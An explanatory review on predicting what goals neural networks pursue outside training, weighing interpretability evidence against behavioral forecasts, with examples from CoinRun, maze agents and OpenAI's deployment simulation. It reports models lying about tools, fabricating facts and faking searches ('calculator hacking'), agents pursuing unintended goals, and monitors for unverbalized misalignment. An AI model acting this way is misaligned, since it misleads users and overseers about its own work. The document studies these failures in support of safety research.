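# Predicting the goals a neural network pursues outside its training distribution: internal mechanisms versus behavioral extrapolation

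## Why training behavior does not settle what a network will pursue elsewhere

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on chosen examples or tasks. The designers choose the examples and the scoring method, but not the computation the network uses to score well, and they usually do not know what that computation is. This matters when the network receives out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training inputs. The network may break down, or it may stay competent but pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Someone who wants to predict this can study the network's past behavior, its internal workings, or both.

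The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so memorizing a few routes would not have been enough. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

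It is harder to say how strongly the coin attracted the agent, if at all, because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than they estimated a policy that ignored it would. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), used a different baseline agent, which got the coin 55.50% of the time. The standard trained agent did only 3.63% better, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which is good evidence that it was not using the coin to decide where to go.

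A little variety in the coin's position during training changes the agent's behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. The network could therefore learn to seek the coin, but the original levels did not train it to, because running right earned the same score.

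### Several goals, one training record

Besides "get the coin" and "run right", the training record also fits "go to the wall", a goal that Langosco and colleagues tested. Their network has two outputs: an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and across 950 images its estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. A forecaster who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Evidence from inside a network can therefore also mislead, if it comes from a part that does not control the behavior in question.

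Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the general point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, which assign scores to outcomes, if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. If U and Ũ differ greatly in some other setting, and the training method may return any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions, then it may return one that optimizes Ũ in the new setting. This shows only that such an outcome is possible, since real training methods have inductive biases that favor some equally good solutions over others.

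Those leanings are hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, favoring color over shape, in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained maze agents on colored shapes but found that shape usually mattered more than color. Both teams used convolutional networks, a design common in image processing, yet a rule of thumb from one experiment would have failed in the other.

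### Failures of goals and failures of competence

For forecasting, a network pursues a goal if its choices keep leading to the same kind of outcome when obstacles and locations change. This definition concerns behavior and doesn't require the network to have a desire or represent the goal internally. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization similarly. In the new setting, the network must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that light further tuning would bring out good performance, but its behavior fits a different goal.

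An agent studied by Shah and colleagues shows the reason for the competence requirement. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of competence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and collected repeated penalties. It scored well below an agent that does nothing, which scores around zero.

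Langosco and colleagues quantify the distinction by comparing two explanations of an observed path. The first is that the path comes from an agent seeking some reward. The path's probability under this explanation is the sum, over all candidate rewards, of its probability given the reward times the reward's prior probability. The second is that the path comes from a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal, and the sum runs over such rules instead. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent explanation fits better but the policy earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid world, paths that reliably led to the wrong square had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower is a better fit). For an incompetent policy, the figures were 72 and 69, and the method gave it only a 7% chance of being an agent.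 The sums are too big to compute in large environments.

Repeated choices are a more practical measure of goals. Brown and Young trained 298 maze agents and tested each one 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairings of 24 objects, with both objects placed in a maze. For each agent, they then gave every object a score s so that the agent's chance of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))). Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the favored object in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time. Training had not forced the agents to be this consistent. Their choices between unfamiliar objects were orderly enough to count as goals in the behavioral sense.

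Language models can show the same gap between having an ability and using it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) further trained a small model on a narrow set of examples to answer as one of two characters. Each question was labeled A or B, and the same questions appeared under both labels. "Alice" answered correctly under A and refused under B, and "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model answered as each character about half the time and got 40% right under either label. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone raised accuracy to 63% under A and lowered it to zero under B. The model could still answer the questions, but it now responded as Alice nearly every time. Anyone extrapolating from the rising A score would have been badly wrong about B. The researchers built the model to fail in this way,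 so the experiment does not show how often such failures arise on their own.

### Two kinds of forecast

Behavioral extrapolation predicts a network's future behavior from its past inputs and outputs alone. An internal forecast also uses the network's weights or its activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects its patients. It then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug keeps constant. The AI might have learned either of two causal models, both of which match every outcome in the old data. For the new patients, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 and treatment 0 with probability 0.2 under one model. Under the other, the probabilities are 0.4 for treatment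 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. We cannot tell from any amount of data on the old patients which treatment the AI will now prefer, which is a theoretical reason to want internal evidence.

The result is narrower than it may look. Bellot and colleagues also give conditions under which past behavior does rule out some choices, and these are easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old data. Their "internal model" is a mathematical description that tracks the AI's behavior, and they don't claim that it shows how the AI actually works. Knowing that model would help a forecaster, as Friedl and colleagues also point out, but whether anyone can recover it from a real network's weights is a separate, empirical question.

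Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, are betting that knowledge of a network's mechanisms can be used to predict its behavior in new conditions, where patterns in its past behavior no longer hold. A mechanism here is a part of the computation with a known causal role in producing the output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behavior from its mechanisms, "even on arbitrary inputs".

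The claim that internal measurements help predict a network's behavior outside its training distribution could be false, so it should be stated in a form that can be tested. One test compares two forecasters who have the same record of the network's behavior, only one of whom also has measurements of its internals. The uplift from internal evidence is how much more accurately the better-informed forecaster predicts out-of-distribution behavior. If the uplift is zero, the measurements added nothing for that network and that change of conditions.

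The question has become more pressing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves outside observers less to read. The AI company Anthropic gives this as one reason for moving its interpretability team away from the long-term aim of explaining networks completely (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now favors work likely to help safety within about 18 months, and it aims in part to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

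### When the forecast comes, and what it is about

Before training, a forecaster has only the training plan, the data and the starting network, but developers can still change the plan if the forecast is unfavorable. Brown and Young made forecasts at this stage without examining the networks' internals. They simulated how training would raise or lower the value of each color and shape, using 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When they fitted the simulation only to agents trained on a single goal, it still predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals in succession. During training, a forecaster can examine saved copies of the network to predict how it will change. After training, the weights are fixed, and the uncertainty is about how the network will respond to new inputs.

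Forecasts also differ in what they predict. A forecast may be about a goal, such as whether an agent will seek the coin or the end of the level, or about a rate of misbehavior, such as the share of harmful replies a model will give after fine-tuning. It may also be about whether a particular answer will be correct, which Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) try to predict in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

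Most of the evidence is about predicting rates and single answers, which are easier to predict than goals. Success with these does not automatically carry over to goals, since a forecaster may know that an answer will be wrong without knowing what goal, if any, the network is pursuing. Direct tests on goals come mainly from small game-playing agents, including a much-studied maze-solving network.

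### Tools for looking inside

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that activations carry rich information about the computation but are opaque to a human reader.

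A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. Researchers train it on activations recorded from inputs with known labels. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations. Because a probe is itself trained, it can also learn to detect something that merely accompanied the label in its training data, much as the CoinRun agent learned to head for the right-hand side.

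A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network, trained without labels, that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognizable, but the rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4, a 2023 language model, with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained on general text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat data had them. A dictionary may therefore lack features that matter when the network's inputs change.

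An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, an activation or a weight, made to see what it causes. The invisible coin and the permeable wall were interventions on inputs. To intervene on activations, a researcher alters a feature and checks whether the behavior changes as the proposed mechanism implies. Such a test can show that a correlation found by a probe reflects a mechanism.

### Two scores

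Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that a network will misbehave in each of four cases.

| Case | Forecast | Misbehaved? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | no |
| 3 | 0.4 | yes |
| 4 | 0.1 | no |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case has a higher forecast than a random negative one. The forecaster correctly ranks three of the four pairs of a positive and a negative case here, but places case 2 above case 3, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

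The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The gaps are 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so the score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.01)/4 = 0.185. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25.

The AUROC and the Brier score can disagree. If the forecaster halves all four probabilities, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the Brier score worsens to about 0.259, slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time. A high AUROC is enough for deciding which cases to inspect first, but deciding whether a network is safe enough to release requires accurate probabilities. A skill score shows how much the extra evidence improved those probabilities by comparing the forecast's error with that of a simpler forecast.

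## Why an internal mechanism might hold where a behavioral pattern fails

In training, the CoinRun agent reliably went to the coin, but anyone who predicted that it would keep doing so would have been wrong as soon as the coin moved away from the wall. A pattern fitted to behavior depends on correlations in the data, which can break when conditions change. The network's output comes from a computation carried out by its weights, and moving the coin does not change the weights. A forecaster who knows how that computation turns inputs into outputs should therefore be able to work out what the network will do when familiar inputs occur in unfamiliar combinations.

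That conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Philosophers and statisticians had worked out most of them before anyone applied them to neural networks.

### Relations that survive interventions

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, calls a generalization invariant if it keeps holding under some class of interventions on the conditions it mentions and correctly gives the resulting change in the outcome. To test whether X affects Y, an intervention on X must account for the whole change in X, affect Y only through X, if at all, and be uncorrelated with Y's other causes. For example, a falling barometer reading goes with storms because a drop in air pressure causes both. Lowering the reading by hand is an intervention, and it doesn't cause a storm.

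A generalization can hold under many changes and still not be invariant. Woodward's example is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes", which stays true in any weather. It is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket would not turn the penny into a dime. "The agent goes to the coin" is the same kind of generalization. It held in every training level, but however much the levels varied, the coin was always at the wall.

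A relationship can also be invariant within one domain and not outside it. An equation that relates a plant's height to water and fertilizer may hold for modest changes in either but fail for huge ones, or if someone heats the plant to 1000°C. Woodward argues that the equation still explains the plant's height within its domain, even if nobody can say where the domain ends. That standard is reasonable for explanation but too weak for forecasting, because a forecaster has to know whether the new case lies inside the domain.

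### Two networks with the same training behavior

A small network illustrates the argument. Its two inputs, coin and wall, are the horizontal positions of a coin and a wall relative to the agent, from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). Its output is w1·coin + w2·wall, and the agent moves right if the output is positive and left if it is negative. In training, the two inputs are always equal. The "coin network" has weights (0.9, 0.1) and the "wall network" has weights (0.1, 0.9).

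| Coin | Wall | Coin network | Wall network |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Since each pair of weights adds up to 1, the networks behave identically on every training input. When the coin is on the left and the wall on the right, the coin network goes left and the wall network goes right. Anyone who had read the weights could have calculated this before the coin moved.

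The training behavior also fits the simpler equation output = k·coin, with k = 1. But k is the sum w1 + w2, so changing either weight changes k. Woodward discusses pairs of equation systems related in this way, which imply exactly the same statistics but predict different results from interventions. Woodward chooses between them by asking whether one can change each coefficient without disturbing the others, as with a machine whose parts can be altered separately. The two weights pass this test, but k combines two mechanisms in one coefficient.

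Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn invariance into a condition that one can check statistically. Suppose that data on a target Y and some predictors X come from several environments, labeled e. A set S of predictors satisfies the condition if, in every environment,

Y^e = g(X_S^e, ε^e),

where the function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same throughout, and the noise is independent of the predictors in S. In other words, the distribution of Y given those predictors never changes, however much the predictors themselves do. Peters and colleagues prove for linear causal models that the complete set of Y's direct causes satisfies the condition, provided that nobody intervenes on Y itself. An incomplete set may fail. In one set of gene-knockout experiments, the activity of a gene called YMR321C varied much more after the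 knockouts than before. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, its distribution did not differ significantly between the two.

Invariant causal prediction tests every set of predictors and keeps only the variables common to all the sets that pass. A set passes if the distribution of the output given those predictors is the same in every environment. Suppose the output is that of the coin network, and every environment is a batch of ordinary training levels. Then {coin}, {wall} and {coin, wall} all pass, and so does the empty set, because the distribution of the output is the same in every batch. These sets share no variable, so the method identifies no cause, which is the right answer given such data. If we add an environment in which coin and wall sometimes differ, only {coin, wall} passes.

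This result also limits the case for internal evidence. Once a forecaster has seen the small network act where coin and wall differ, they can calculate both weights from its behavior alone, since two suitable outputs give two equations in two unknowns. Reading the weights helps most when nobody can run such tests or there are too many combinations of inputs to try.

### From a whole network to a usable account

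The condition of Peters and colleagues is trivially satisfied if S contains all the inputs and g is the network itself. If the weights stay fixed, g is the same function in every environment. (Fine-tuning would break this, because it is in effect an intervention on Y.) A complete mechanism therefore always exists and always carries over. But a list of billions of weights is hard to use for forecasting, except by running the network on the new inputs. Researchers want a shorter account they can reason with, such as "the agent follows the coin", and the shorter account may fail to carry over.

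Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), give a condition for a short account to be true of a large system. Let L be the network, treated as a causal model in which every activation is a variable, and let H be a simpler model with a few variables. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i in an agreed set,

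τ(the result of L under i) = the result of H under ω(i).

One can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model, and the answers must agree.

Suppose H is "move toward the coin", τ keeps only the sign of the output, and the agreed interventions set each input to −1 or +1. H gives the right direction for the coin network in all four input combinations, but the wrong direction for the wall network in the two where coin and wall differ. If the agreed set contains only cases where coin = wall, H is correct for both networks. The strength of a claim that an algorithm describes a network therefore depends on which interventions were used to test it.

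Researchers can also intervene on the network's internal parts. A common test is to replace an activation from one input with the value it took on another. Suppose that one hidden unit in the coin network holds 0.9·coin and another holds 0.1·wall. We run the network with both inputs at +1, then overwrite the coin unit with its value from a run with both inputs at −1. The output is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. The same swap in the wall network gives −0.1 + 0.9 = +0.8. The swap uses only runs on ordinary training inputs, but it distinguishes the two networks, which no training input can do by itself. Internal access therefore lets an experimenter break a correlation inside the network even if every available input preserves it.

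### A term that never shows up in training

Now suppose the coin network's output includes one more term, 2·max(0, |coin − wall| − 1). In training, coin = wall, so the term is zero. With the coin at −1 and the wall at +1, it adds 2. The output is now −0.8 + 2 = +1.2, and the agent runs right, away from the coin.

An ordinary network can compute this term with two hidden units, max(0, coin − wall − 1) and max(0, wall − coin − 1), each multiplied by 2. Both units output zero on every training input, so activations recorded in training do not show that the units matter, and deleting them would not change the training score. Training on these levels would not necessarily remove them, because it adjusts weights by following gradients, and the gradient through a unit stuck at zero is zero. The units could therefore be left over from the network's random initial weights or from earlier training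 on other data.

Interventions can also miss the extra term. The swap between two training runs still gives −0.8, because the two extra units receive the inputs directly and coin equals wall in each run. A mild behavioral test misses it as well. With the coin at 0 and the wall at +1, the gap is exactly 1, so the extra term is still zero and the output is 0.1, as the simple account predicts. In a network this small, however, anyone who reads all the weights will find the term.

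A forecast from a mechanism thus depends on three things. The account of the mechanism must include whatever will matter under the new conditions. The mechanism must still be active there and drive the output. The forecaster must know fairly precisely what the shift will be. Someone who knows every weight in the altered coin network, but knows only that the coin will be somewhere on the left and the wall at +0.5, cannot predict which way the agent will go. If the coin is at −0.5, the output is −0.4 and the agent goes left. If the coin is at −1, the output is +0.15 and the agent goes right.

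### The extrapolator's circle

Showing that the same mechanism is at work under new conditions is difficult without already knowing what happens there. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem, the "extrapolator's circle", in *Across the Boundaries*. Suppose we want to learn from rats whether a chemical harms people. We need to know that rats and people are alike in the relevant respects, but if we knew enough about the chemical's effects in people to establish that, we would not need the rats. A solution must work with partial knowledge of people and allow for some differences between them and rats. Steel proposes learning the mechanism in rats, then comparing rats and people only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that affect the outcome.

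Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, suggests that many problems in research on large language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation. The circle is less of a problem for a trained network in one respect. The network has the same weights on new inputs as it had when researchers studied it, whereas rats and people are different organisms. But different parts of the network may be active, as with the two dormant units, or the same parts may do different things, as with attention heads (parts that move information between positions in a text) whose role changes when the inputs shift. The direct way to check for such changes is to run the network on the new inputs, but that also shows us its output, so we no longer need to predict it.

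A comparison like Steel's may still help. Researchers could run the network on a small sample of the new inputs, check whether the parts their account relies on still work as expected and whether other parts have become active, and then use the account to forecast behavior on the remaining inputs. This works only if the sample is representative. The circle still applies fully to forecasts made before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning will change the weights.

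Evidence about mechanisms is also more useful for predicting that good behavior will fail than that it will continue. If the part of the network responsible for good behavior in training is inactive on the new inputs, there is little reason to expect the behavior to continue. But even if that part is active, something else may override it. For example, when the altered coin network moves away from the coin, its weight of 0.9 on the coin is intact and still pushes the output toward left.

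### When a simplified network stops matching the original

Researchers have tested whether simple accounts of real networks still hold on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers, the design behind most language models, to predict the closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep. The networks were perfect on new strings with familiar structures, nearly perfect on unfamiliar structures, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

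To close a bracket correctly, a network must find the most recent opening bracket that still has no partner. The second layer did this by comparing vectors computed at each position. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors using several common interpretability methods, one of which kept only the few directions that captured most of the variation in 1,000 training strings. With four directions left, the simplified network matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures their predictions differed considerably, but the original still got nearly everything right, so someone who treated those four directions as the mechanism would have predicted failures that did not happen.

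Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Transformers trained on this task tend to put almost all of their final layer's attention on the most recent unmatched bracket. The researchers made the network attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, a change that does not depend on any data. The simplified network matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A forecaster therefore cannot correct for simplification by always being slightly more optimistic or always slightly more pessimistic.

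Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones that the network needed for harder strings. A feature can account for little of the variation in training and still be essential outside it. Fitting the simplification to some of the shifted data might narrow the gap, but the forecaster would already need that data.

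They found a similar gap in somewhat larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though more deeply nested Java made no discernible difference. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying a single attention head cut agreement on these words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. Because the networks were small and the researchers simplified one component at a time, the gaps may be larger or smaller in current models. But in a network of any size, a check on familiar data cannot detect the loss of something that matters only on unfamiliar data.

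The same problem came up again in November 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons in transformers are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Part of its evidence was that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations, in networks that use only some of their neurons for each input, raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) replied that such results depend heavily on the texts used to obtain them. Similarly, removing the two dormant units from the altered coin network would not raise its training error. The post proposes trying the methods on gibberish, on malicious prompts and on new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps predict a model's behavior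 better than just reading the prompt.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An account may describe no real mechanism at all, which is worse than being incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

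The inclusion of causal analyses means that an intervention does not guarantee that a mechanism has been found. Méloux and colleagues propose treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternative accounts of the computation. They also ask whether the data could single out one explanation even in principle. The toy networks' training inputs could not, because coin and wall explained the behavior on them equally well.

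### How far away complete accounts are

A complete account of a large model would mostly remove the worries about missing terms. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued such an account by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behavior, but this is no longer its main focus. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that the team now works on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that inspect activations directly are more urgently needed.

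In some recent work, the team investigated why models misbehaved in particular incidents. This is easier than forecasting in that the investigator already knows the conditions and the outcome. The explanation also has to hold only for that incident, while a forecaster needs one that will hold for cases that have not happened yet.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems it could work on directly and measure its progress on. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagrees with this change and defends the goal of understanding networks fully. It argues in part that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to tell what is going on, and it points to progress in finding circuits (small sets of connected components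 that carry out a task) that are both simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network.

That may turn out to be right, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights the way they can read the coin network's. Forecasters have to work with partial accounts, mostly drawn from activations on inputs that someone chose. The invariance argument does not guarantee that such accounts will hold under new conditions.

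## Building the behavioral forecast that internal evidence must beat

A partial account of a network's mechanisms helps a forecaster only if it improves on what they could have predicted without it. That simpler forecast is the baseline, and a weak baseline makes any new method look good. For the CoinRun agent, the weakest behavioral forecast is that it will keep collecting coins because it always has. A forecaster can do better by building some levels with the coin in an unusual place, watching the agent run past it, and predicting the same for other such levels. This doesn't require examining the network's internals. A behavioral forecaster can use the network's record, deliberate tests, the training plan and the records of similar networks, and internal evidence has to improve on a forecast that uses all of these.

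### Predicting no change

Persistence is the forecast that nothing will change. If the last model lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, persistence predicts the same rate for the next model. It cannot predict which way a rate will move, but it is often close because successive versions of a product tend to behave alike.

Image classifiers once seemed to allow a forecast almost as simple. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many classifiers' accuracy on familiar images with their accuracy on shifted ones. On many datasets the results fell close to a straight line,

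Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Having fitted a and b to older classifiers, a forecaster could predict a new one's accuracy on shifted images from its ordinary test score. The same paper found weaker correlations for images of tissue samples and for some artificial corruptions. Teney and colleagues (2022) then found real datasets on which classifiers that did better on familiar images did worse on shifted ones, and Sanyal and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can have this effect.

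Even where the line holds, it predicts accuracy, not goals. The coin network and the wall network have the same training score, so any forecast based on that score alone will be the same for both.

### Replaying real conversations

A language model's developer can make a better forecast by running the new model on real conversations before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this.

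1. Sample messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the rest. What remains is called a prefix.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions that another model will use to label each kind of misbehavior, count the cases, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
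5. After the release, label real conversations with the same instructions and compare.

If X is the new model and Y the old one, r(X→Y) is the rate at which X misbehaves on prefixes from Y's conversations. This rate is the forecast of r(X), the rate at which X misbehaves once people are using it.

The researchers applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and to 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to inventing the results of a tool. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but froze the final GPT-5.4 forecast after the model's release and before looking at any outcomes.

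One comparison was between the simulation and Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI tests made from prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. There were only 13 cases that both methods covered and where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those tests, so the scores were tied, and a tie counted as a wrong prediction. Without these three cases, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

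Persistence was harder to beat. The table gives four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Persistence (GPT-5.2's rate) | Simulation | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the actual count of K cases in N replies, using −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N, where lower is better. The result was closer to a tie than a loss for the simulation, which scored better than persistence on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but slightly worse on average. A test found no support for the simulation being better overall (p-value 0.66). Common kinds of misbehavior dominate the average. The simulation's error on fabricated facts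 alone outweighs its whole deficit, but without its success on lying about tools, it would have lost by much more.

The simulation beat persistence in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. This finding has limited use because forecasters don't know in advance which rates will change. Selecting the cases that changed also guarantees that persistence is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all of them.

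The correlation between predicted and actual rates, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts for the three models, is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence.

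The largest miss was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. Since the model and the prefixes matched real use, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. That difference explained most of the largest errors, and with a faithful environment the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect a mismatch, since corrected, between the software they used to sample replies and the version running in ChatGPT.

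Simulation is harder for agents, whose actions depend on files and online services that change. For a set of internal coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model, the simulator, imitate the tools' responses. It could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services. A judge model then tried to identify the real run in a pair of one real and one simulated run. When the simulator had these resources, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the rate was 11.6%.

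Outsiders can run a cruder version with prefixes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. A fair baseline for internal evidence therefore depends on who is making the forecast. If a developer has private conversation logs, its internal evidence should have to beat the more accurate forecast those logs allow.

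### Forecasting goals from training history

Deployment simulation predicts rates of misbehavior. The best behavioral forecasts of goals come from Brown and Young's maze agents, which chose between pairs of colored shapes.

One forecast uses the object scores described earlier, which Brown and Young fitted to the agent's own choices in the same way as chess Elo ratings. They included "no goal" as another competitor because some episodes ended before the agent reached either object. These scores fail if the agent's preferences are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The scores were 89.73% accurate on pairs left out of the fitting, excluding near-ties, so circular preferences must have been uncommon. A method that claims to read such an agent's goals from its activations should have to match that accuracy, given the same record of choices.

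The second forecast doesn't use the agent's own choices at all. Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, starts from the training plan and simulates how the agent's preferences will form. Each object has a list φ of ten zeros and ones, with a one for its color and a one for its shape. The simulated agent has a list w of ten numbers, the latent variables, and a table S converts these into a value for each color and shape. An object's value is

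v = φ·(Sw),

which is just the value of its color plus the value of its shape. Faced with A and B, the agent reaches A first with probability e^(v_A)/(e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Training with one goal object and no distractions changes w so as to increase

J = Π + τ·h(Π),

where Π = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) is the probability of reaching the goal and h(Π) = −Π ln Π − (1 − Π) ln(1 − Π) is larger the less certain the outcome. Without the second term, v would keep growing. The gradient of J is (1 − τv)·Π(1 − Π)·Sᵀφ, which is zero once v = 1/τ. At that point,

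w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old)/|Sᵀφ|²]·Sᵀφ.

A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers once for all the agents: the 55 adjustable entries of the table S, τ, and a common starting value for the entries of w.

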